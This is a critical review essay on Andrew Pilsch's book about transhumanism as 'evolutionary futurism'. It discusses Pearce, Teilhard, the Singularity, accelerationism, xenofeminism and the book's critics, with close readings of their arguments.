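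Pearce is Pilsch's main example. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering throughout the living world, over a thousand years or so. He argues that pain evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and that a different signal could serve the same function. People could act on "gradients of well-being", moving from good states towards better ones. He would permit people to live like the laboratory rat that stimulates its own brain for days, but he does not want everyone to live that way, and he points out that extra dopamine can make animals more active. In 2010 he expected that within a decade or two parents would be able to choose among variants of SCN9A, a gene that affects sensitivity to pain.

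Pilsch's first objection comes from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who wrote a dialogue on whether thought could survive the death of the sun. One speaker wants to move minds into sturdier hardware. The other answers that we think because it hurts not to understand something, and that a machine without this "pain of the unthought" would have no reason to start thinking. Pilsch finds this persuasive, but says it complicates Pearce's programme without defeating it. That seems right, because Pearce could reply that an unsolved problem might just feel less good than a solved one, though nobody knows whether that difference would keep a person working on a hard problem for ten years.

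The second objection comes from Teilhard, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose books the Catholic Church suppressed during his lifetime. He thought matter on Earth had organised itself into layers, first rock, then life, and now thought, which he called the noösphere. He believed railways, aeroplanes and radio waves were drawing this last layer together by making each person present "in every corner of the earth". It would converge on Omega, a single centre of personality in which individuals would unite while remaining distinct. He compared this most closely to the believer's relation to God, except that this God would come into being in the future.

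Teilhard fits Pilsch's definition far better than Ouspensky does, because in his account machines help cause the change. He also expected the change to be painful. He had been a stretcher bearer in the First World War, and in *The Cosmic Life* (1916) he wrote that whoever serves the whole must agree to be "the fragment of steel on the surface of the blade" that flies off at the first blow. He closed *The Phenomenon of Man* by comparing human history to the way of the Cross.

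Pilsch contrasts Teilhard's view of suffering with Pearce's, but the two men are talking about different things. Teilhard mostly means the suffering that some people endure to bring the future about. Pearce wants to remove suffering from the future once it arrives, and a person could sacrifice himself for that goal. Pilsch also groups Pearce with an "ego-driven, hyperindividualist" transhumanism, which is an odd description because Pearce wants to relieve the suffering of every animal on Earth.

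Bostrom rejected Teilhard as a mystic. Pilsch defends Teilhard using the engineer K. Eric Drexler's distinction between scientists, who try to understand, and engineers, who try to build. On this view, Teilhard is closer to science than the transhumanists, who mostly want designs that work. But Drexler also says that a single failed prediction can refute a scientific theory, and Pilsch admits that Teilhard made no falsifiable claims.

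Bostrom also described Teilhard's Omega as a version of the Singularity. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described the Singularity as the point after which "a new reality rules". In a 1993 essay, he listed four ways of reaching it. Greater-than-human intelligence might arise in a computer, in a network, in people closely linked with computers, or in people enhanced through biology. The new intelligence would then design a better one, and so on. Vinge guessed that this would begin between 2005 and 2030.

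Only the last two routes clearly match Pilsch's formula, in which our machines evolve us. In the first, the machines go ahead and people stay as they are. Pilsch also misstates the mathematics. He says that an exponential function eventually "explodes to infinity", and this is where the name comes from. But a quantity that grows in proportion to its size (dx/dt = kx) is finite at every date. To become infinite at a particular date T, it has to grow faster, for instance in proportion to its square (dx/dt = kx²), which gives x = 1/(k(T − t)). An exponential curve such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, has no special point, so it cannot by itself show that a break is coming, and anyone who predicts one also has to argue for the feedback.

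Pilsch blames the biologist Julian Huxley for the loss of Teilhard's communal vision. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, and in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" he said that man had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Pilsch argues that Huxley replaced Teilhard's collective humanity with the individual, and with an elite of individuals.

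Pilsch's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He quotes Teilhard calling personality "a prison from which we must try to escape", but the sentence begins "personality is seen as", and Teilhard seems to be reporting a view he means to correct. Pilsch notes that Teilhard mentions an elite only in a footnote, and that the word is in inverted commas in the French. The French text also refers to the "conduite", or leadership, of a few, which the English translator left out. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Huxley says that the species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity".

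### Quizzes and supplements

Pilsch thinks transhumanists have a credibility problem (pp. 21–24). They seem to lack rigour when they talk like mystics, and they seem absurdly serious about far-fetched ideas when they talk like Ettinger. Many have therefore dropped the more radical claims, and Pilsch calls the result domesticated evolutionary futurism.

One example is FM-2030's later book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), which contains more than two hundred pages of *Cosmopolitan*-style quizzes, including "How Fluid Are You?" and "How High Tech Is Your Attention Span?" FM-2030 told readers that transhumans were "the earliest manifestations of new evolutionary beings", and readers could apparently become transhuman by buying the right gadgets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman provide another example. Their book *Fantastic Voyage* advised people on how to stay alive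 until radical life extension arrived. They also founded Ray and Terry's Longevity Products, which sold green tea extract and melatonin and urged customers to "reprogram your outdated system".

In Pilsch's view, transhumanism lost the expectation that a changed being would need new philosophies and new ways of living together. Someone who takes a pill to change himself is still a customer. Pilsch adds that he also becomes a product, since he builds a personal brand out of what he buys, as contemporary capitalism already encourages everyone to do. A self-described transhumanist once told Pilsch on Twitter that the movement was just "people interested in using technology to help people", a definition broad enough to include most dentists.

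The Twitter user, however, made transhumanism modest, whereas Kurzweil and Grossman kept its most extravagant promise and used it to sell melatonin through their supplement company. Their book is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Transhumanism was not clearly wilder in its early years. FM-2030 was one of its founders, and the thousand years of beaches and records that Ettinger imagined already resembled a long holiday.

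The idea is also hard to reconcile with Pilsch's definition, under which every evolutionary futurist has to make a strange future feel familiar. He needs a way to tell when a futurist has made the future too familiar. A workable test would be whether listeners are still meant to become different. More's letter to Mother Nature passes despite its polite tone, but a quiz about attention spans does not.

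### A mode of inquiry

Natasha Vita-More, who published a "Transhuman Manifesto" in 1983, would reject much of this picture. *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (Vita-More, 2026) describes transhumanism as "a mode of inquiry rather than an ideology". Its practitioners examine how new technologies affect identity, ability and responsibility. They consider several plausible futures without predicting any one of them, and ask how a technology interacts with economic incentives, social norms and biological limits.

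She responds to common criticisms of transhumanism. Transhumanists, she writes, have no agreed economic system and don't think technology can fix everything. Utilitarian reasoning is one of several approaches they use, along with virtue ethics and the ethics of care. Some take the Singularity seriously and others doubt it. Transhumanists reject coercive eugenics and defend "morphological freedom", a person's right to alter their own body or to refuse alteration. She also denies that they assume progress is inevitable or seek perfection, which would imply a final state with nothing left to improve.

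On ethics, the quarrel over Mill and Nietzsche supports Vita-More's description of transhumanism as a field of inquiry, which is a useful correction to critics who treat Kurzweil as the whole movement. But a field of inquiry does not usually need to tell people what to hope for. Vita-More wrote in her 1983 manifesto, "Let us choose to be transhumanist", and she calls transhumanism a "worldview" in the *Transhumanism Affirmation*, the document for which she wrote her list of corrections. Her new description fits transhumanist scholarship in journals better than it fits the movement's efforts to win people over. By Pilsch's standard it is also somewhat domesticated, although she still treats the posthuman as a possible development of the species.

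### Frye and the missing minus sign

Joshua Frye, in *The Holism ± Reductionism Dialectic and Transhumanism’s Terministic Screens*, also studies the movement's language, and he is much less hopeful about it. He draws on the critic Kenneth Burke, who held that any vocabulary is a screen that directs attention to some things and away from others. Burke also called man "rotten with perfection", meaning that people feel driven to carry out whatever their terms imply and mistake the result for a discovery about the world.

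Frye finds such a drive in the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined minds in mechanical bodies and a "humanly controlled universe". Bernal's description of the body as a mechanism that houses a mind made replacing it seem like routine maintenance. Frye's best example is from 2015, when a transhumanist told *Harper's* that if we feel compassion for our pets and for a hurt squirrel, we should also help the zebra that a lion is eating. He then suggested engineering lions into herbivores and redesigning ecosystems "from the ground up". Each step follows from the one before, but he never asks what role lions play in an ecosystem.

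A perfectionist in Burke's sense needs only a vocabulary and the urge to follow its implications to the end, which people can do while calling every stage provisional. So Vita-More does not rule out this kind of perfectionism when she says that transhumanists have no perfect final state in mind.

Frye is less convincing on the present-day movement. He asks why its logo, an "h" with a plus sign, has no minus sign for what people would give up. But the Transhumanist Declaration, which he reprints, warns of scenarios in which we lose "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable" and adds that "not all change is progress". He relies mostly on Bernal and Huxley to show that transhumanists believe history has a fixed direction.

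Frye and Pilsch both quote Huxley's sentence about the managing director. Pilsch thinks it marks the point where a better idea went wrong, so he goes back to Teilhard to recover that idea. Frye notes that Huxley goes on to call the job man's "inescapable destiny", and he objects to the destiny itself. Going back to Teilhard doesn't answer that objection, because Teilhard also gave history a destination, which he called the Omega Point. More and Vita-More at least say that progress has no final stage.

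## From rhetoric to utopian politics, and the objections

More calls progress without a final stage "extropia". He coined the term as an alternative to utopia, which he takes to mean a perfect society with nothing left to improve. Martine Rothblatt, a transhumanist who writes about copying minds into software, also rejects the word "utopian", but because it suggests unrealistic dreaming. In a 2011 collection of exchanges between transhumanists and academic critics, she wrote that transhumanists are "no more utopian or naïve" than the people who fought for railways, public health and universal education in the nineteenth century.

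Pilsch thinks neither objection applies to what the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson means by Utopia, which Jameson writes with a capital letter (pp. 16–24). Jameson's Utopia is a method for imagining alternatives to capitalism. The fantasy moves people to political action but never comes true, because any part of it they build becomes ordinary. In the early 1990s people placed such hopes in the Internet, and they later had to place them elsewhere. Pilsch sees extropia receding in the same way and concludes that transhumanists are Utopians in spite of themselves.

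But Jameson looks to a future beyond capitalism, and More did not. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, recalls that More founded the Extropy Institute to promote a free-market philosophy of immortality, and sums up its outlook as "No death! No taxes!" Pilsch argues (p. 23) that More's ideas undermine capitalism anyway, because they would do away with the kind of human self it depends on. Perhaps they would, but someone with a metabrain and a thousand years to live could still own shares and accumulate wealth through compound interest.

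Few people still put utopian hopes in the welfare state, and Pilsch wants to move such hopes from the state to the body. He bases this on an account of the present economy. The critic Jeffrey Nealon argues that companies used to grow by finding new markets, but now get more out of the ones they have, until the final product "is you and me". The Italian Marxist Franco Berardi adds that most work now happens in the mind, while the body sits at a screen and types. Pilsch reasons that if capitalism now trains minds as factories once trained bodies, a rhetoric of expanding the mind could be an antidote.

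The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy doesn't follow from it. A typist who could concentrate for twenty hours might just be more useful to an employer. Whether expanding people's minds would make them freer depends on who owns the improvements and who can afford them, and people usually settle such questions through states.

### Growing new organs

In *Postmodernism* (1991), Jameson puzzles over the maze-like lobby of the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles. He writes that such architecture is "something like an imperative to grow new organs" and to expand our senses and bodies to dimensions that may be impossible. Wendy Chun takes the organs as a metaphor for grasping our place in a larger system, and Nealon reads a similar passage about a "new mutation" as describing something like class consciousness. Pilsch asks, "What if Jameson means this literally?" (p. 20). He constructs a "transhuman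 Jameson" who thinks people must evolve to cope with media that overwhelm them.

This fails as an interpretation of Jameson. Jameson hedges with "something like", and Pilsch reports that Jameson's response to the hotel is "cognitive mapping", which means forming a picture of where one stands in the world economy. People can do that without any change to their anatomy. In a note on page 210, Pilsch more or less concedes that he is reading Jameson against Jameson's own account of his work.

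The literal reading is more interesting as a proposal. When a system becomes too complicated for people to understand, they can simplify it, draw better maps of it or alter themselves, and transhumanists are unusual in taking the last option seriously. But in one of the passages Pilsch quotes in support, Jameson also warned that even the boldest leaps into "radical alternatives" in the history of Utopian writing were little more than projections of the writer's own time. He concluded that the posthuman seemed "more distant and impossible than ever". Ettinger's immortals, with their Simon and Garfunkel records, are an example of such projection.

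### Talking cats

Pilsch thinks one new organ may already be growing on the Internet, and he calls LOLcats "the chief symptom of an emerging global intelligence" (p. 173). LOLcats are photographs of cats with misspelled captions, such as "I CAN HAS CHEEZBURGER?" They began to spread around 2005, and users of the forum 4Chan posted them every "Caturday".

Pilsch reaches this view through older ideas of a global brain. In 1937 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a microfilm library that could store information but not think. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1961), the world's telephone network wakes up and starts to play with its new powers, as a baby would. Pilsch takes from Clarke the idea that a global mind would need an infancy, and he thinks LOLcats are how such an infant might talk. People make new ones according to shared rules, use the words partly as decoration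 and break up standard English as children do. He also thinks the cats represent us, since a cat struggling with a refrigerator resembles a person struggling with social media and global capitalism.

Some of this is good criticism. Pilsch points out that "Tenso", a Brazilian meme, travelled abroad with its Portuguese caption and stayed funny to people who couldn't read it, which suggests a shared visual language. But people can share a language without sharing a mind, as educated Europeans did with Latin for centuries. It is also hard to see what could count against the theory, because silly images are treated as evidence of a global mind in its infancy, and profound ones would also have been treated as evidence of a global mind.

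The cats don't fit Pilsch's own definition either, because someone who captions a cat "IM IN UR FRIDGE EATIN UR FOODZ" is not depicting a future. Pilsch himself presents an evolutionary leap as near and welcome, so he is now using the rhetoric instead of describing it. His definition is worth keeping, but it works better if it excludes the cats. If the concept covers anything that a critic can describe in evolutionary terms, it covers most of culture and no longer explains what More and Teilhard have in common.

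### Is it just more humanism?

Pilsch complains that social thought has an "apparent allergy" to evolutionary futurism (p. 175). Much of the resistance comes from critical posthumanism, an academic tradition whose members criticise the humanist idea of "the human" and have no wish to enhance it. N. Katherine Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) by attacking Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who expected people to upload their minds into machines. In Pilsch's account, she objected that transhumanists were declaring the body obsolete just when feminists were using it to contest patriarchy.

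Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2009), called transhumanism "an intensification of humanism". In his view, humanists had always defined the human by its escape from animal nature and the body, so transhumanists who want to escape further are continuing the same project. He traced their ideals of perfectibility, rationality and agency to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment.

In a note, Pilsch answers Wolfe that More does not seek perfection. That addresses perfectibility but not rationality or agency, and More's letter to Mother Nature, with its "We have decided", is full of both. Pilsch's better answer, on pages 175–176, is reasonable but concedes most of Wolfe's description. He says that many ethical traditions rest on the idea of the human, and that it seems unwise to abandon that idea when politics, the economy and ecological damage are already dehumanising people. He adds that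 posthumanists are good at taking institutions apart but offer no goal, so he would rather evolve humanism than discard it.

Hayles's objection is strong against anyone who treats the body as information, as Moravec did, but weaker against the rest of Pilsch's material. Mina Loy's woman in labour reaches a wider consciousness through her body, and the second of the two political programmes Pilsch endorses at the end of his book also begins with bodies.

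### Speed and acceleration

The other programme is accelerationist. Accelerationists believe the way beyond capitalism is to push its technological tendencies further. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the name for a group of French philosophers who, after the failed revolt of May 1968, took up Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys summed up their conclusion as "the worse the better".

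In the 1990s Nick Land, who organised a research group at Warwick University with Sadie Plant, went further and looked forward to humanity merging with the flows of capital. In a 2007 blog post he called human imagination "a relatively paltry thing" and described capitalism as a new form of life that had already outgrown it. In Land's version, machines evolve and people are mostly an obstacle. Pilsch sees an uncomfortable likeness between Land and the cheerful FM-2030, who predicted in 1973 that people would rent their houses, yachts and hovercraft and drift happily around the world. Pilsch remarks that many people did end up without property, but with fewer of the luxuries FM-2030 had predicted.

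In their 2013 manifesto, "#Accelerate", Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argue that Land confused speed with acceleration, by which they mean the discovery of new directions. Capitalism moves fast, they write, but "only within a strictly defined set of capitalist parameters". They cite John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that people would eventually work only three hours a day. Much of the expected automation arrived, but work spread into the rest of life, and companies went on selling slightly better gadgets. Pilsch adds that a few more megapixels in a phone camera are only speed, whereas print was acceleration because it changed how people think. He criticises Kurzweil on the same grounds, because Kurzweil's account of progress after the invention of the computer consists mainly of faster computers.

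Williams and Srnicek come closest to transhumanism when they call for expansion beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms". But they write mostly about work and economic planning, and they want "maximal mastery over society and its environment". Their model is Project Cybersyn, an experiment in managing Chile's economy by computer. Pilsch wanted to move utopian hope from the state to the body, but Cybersyn was a government project, so he has endorsed writers who would move much of that hope back to the state.

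They also warn readers never to believe that technology will be enough to save them. Pilsch approves, and on page 199 he contrasts them with transhumanists who have faith that a radical break is inevitable. But he included inevitability in his definition of the rhetoric on page 12, so the politics he likes best begins by giving up part of that rhetoric.

### Xenofeminism

Laboria Cuboniks, a feminist collective, published the "Xenofeminist Manifesto" online in 2015. The manifesto's best-known line is "If nature is unjust, change nature!" The collective argues that appeals to nature have mostly hurt people considered unnatural, including queer, trans and disabled people, who therefore have little to gain from a return to nature. It urges them instead to embrace alienation and use technology to change what others tell them is fixed. The collective wants to abolish gender, by which it means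 building a society where traits now called masculine or feminine no longer determine who has power.

Its members borrow their method from programmers, who release software early and let others improve it. They want universal principles that anyone can revise in the same way. They also want to reclaim reason for feminism, so that people can argue "as no one in particular". In their most concrete example, black-market Internet pharmacies and public archives of medical knowledge helped people obtain and use hormones without the approval of official gatekeepers. The collective wants "free and open source medicine" more generally.

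Pilsch calls this the first fully worked-out political practice of evolutionary futurism (p. 197), and it fits his idea of people who take technology into their bodies. It is also his best reply to Hayles, because someone who takes hormones wants to live in a body, not leave it. Hayles might still object to the collective's fondness for the early, text-only Internet, where nobody could see anyone else's body. Pilsch also faces a problem because human bodies already make these hormones. Taking them can change a person's life, but it does not carry anyone beyond human limits, and by "evolutionary" he seems to mean mainly that the practice is gradual.

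The collective's gradual approach separates it from Land. Its members describe their programme as a wager on "the long game of history", whose results they may never see. But they borrow from Land's group the useful concept of "hyperstition", an idea that sets off feedback as it spreads through a culture and so helps bring about what it describes. Pilsch mentions hyperstition only in passing, although it is the closest his book comes to explaining how a rhetoric could become a politics.

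### A new slogan

Both manifestos contain the phrase "collective self-mastery", which Pilsch explains through Plato's *Gorgias*. In the dialogue, Callicles thinks that the strong should satisfy every appetite. Socrates replies that a man should stop thinking about how long he will live and consider how to live the rest of his life well. Pilsch associates Kurzweil's slogan, "Live long enough to live forever", with Callicles, because the life-extension treatments are expensive and Kurzweil's followers show little interest in any politics beyond present-day capitalism. He suggests replacing the slogan with "live so that the future might live forever" (p. 203).

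This conclusion is surprising because transhumanists promised their listeners that technology would free them from death, and Pilsch now asks those listeners to accept death for the sake of whoever comes next. His position is much closer to Teilhard's fragment of steel than to anything in More. It also removes the most attractive part of the transhumanist promise, the chance that each listener might live to see the future. And it is hard to reconcile with Lee Edelman's argument, which Pilsch used to defend Degler, that people who appeal on behalf of the future tend to preserve the present.

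### From imagination to action

In *An all-too-human future*, Raimondi (2019) reviews the book for *Contemporary Political Theory* along with two others on humanism. She praises Pilsch for showing that transhumanism is far more varied than the dream of downloading a mind into a computer, but she finds it unclear how anyone would get from these visions to political action. She quotes one of the other books to criticize its own editors, arguing that such visions "count for nothing" unless someone can identify the forces that would carry them out.

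Xenofeminists can give a partial answer. They say whom they hope to recruit, and people who share medical knowledge and hormones are already acting. Pilsch's account of Williams and Srnicek is less definite. He says that people will have to struggle for the future, as labour movements did during the Industrial Revolution, but he doesn't say who would do so now.

Raimondi also worries that accelerationists would expand capitalism without changing the conditions on which it works. Williams and Srnicek could reply that she is describing Land, and that they distinguished speed from acceleration to avoid this. That reply fairly states their intent, but to act on the distinction, people would have to judge whether a new technology is more like the printing press or the phone camera before its effects are known. Neither Williams and Srnicek nor Pilsch explain how to do this.

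Her last objection is that self-mastery is a task for individuals, whatever adjective precedes it. She is right about Pilsch, because he draws on Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates says explicitly that he means "each individual ruling himself". Williams and Srnicek had in mind something closer to planning by an institution.

### Futurity and "The Future"

Carrico was writing about futurists in general, four years before Pilsch's book, but his argument applies to the book too. He contrasts "futurity" with "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present: nobody can know how things will turn out, because many people with different interests are struggling over a shared world. He draws here on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared every political act to a birth, since each begins something with unpredictable consequences. "The Future" is a picture that one group makes from its own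 hopes and fears and presents as everybody's destination.

He finds the same trick in the word "enhancement". Every enhancement suits some purposes and means giving up something else, as when an athlete gives up years of other pursuits for a career that soon ends. People who speak of enhancement without saying whom it is for and what is given up are pretending that everyone already agrees. This criticism applies easily to More, who uses "we" to speak for the whole species.

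Utopia in Jameson's sense partly escapes this criticism because it has no destination. Laboria Cuboniks likewise describes an X on a moving map that "does not mark a destination", and anyone may revise the collective's principles. But Carrico also follows Arendt in separating the power people have when they act together from the power to predict and control things, and "maximal mastery" over society sounds like control. A defender could say that dealing with climate change will require a good deal of prediction and control. Carrico doesn't deny that these capacities are useful, but he argues that they can't determine what people should want. Pilsch's new slogan is also open to Carrico's criticism because it includes the definite article, which Carrico calls a "shackle".

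### Readers since 2017

Not every reader found a political programme in the book. In *Andrew Pilsch, Transhumanism*, a short review for *Choice*, White (2017) complained that the book was "rife with 'isms'", cost $108 and had over 600 footnotes. He thought it would interest only a narrow group of scholars. His list of the isms includes "evolutionary utopianism" but not evolutionary futurism, so even a reviewer may not have remembered the book's central term.

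*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critique of speculation about artificial intelligence, cites Pilsch on transhumanists' expectations of immortality, superintelligence and a greater capacity for pleasure, but does not use his concept of evolutionary futurism. Grba asks whether such predictions have any basis and who profits from them. He argues, for example, that leading AI companies use warnings about future dangers to support licensing rules that would favour them. Pilsch's approach could have helped him also ask why listeners find these futures attractive. It would suit predictions in which people merge with their machines better than those in which a superintelligence improves itself and people are unlikely to survive.
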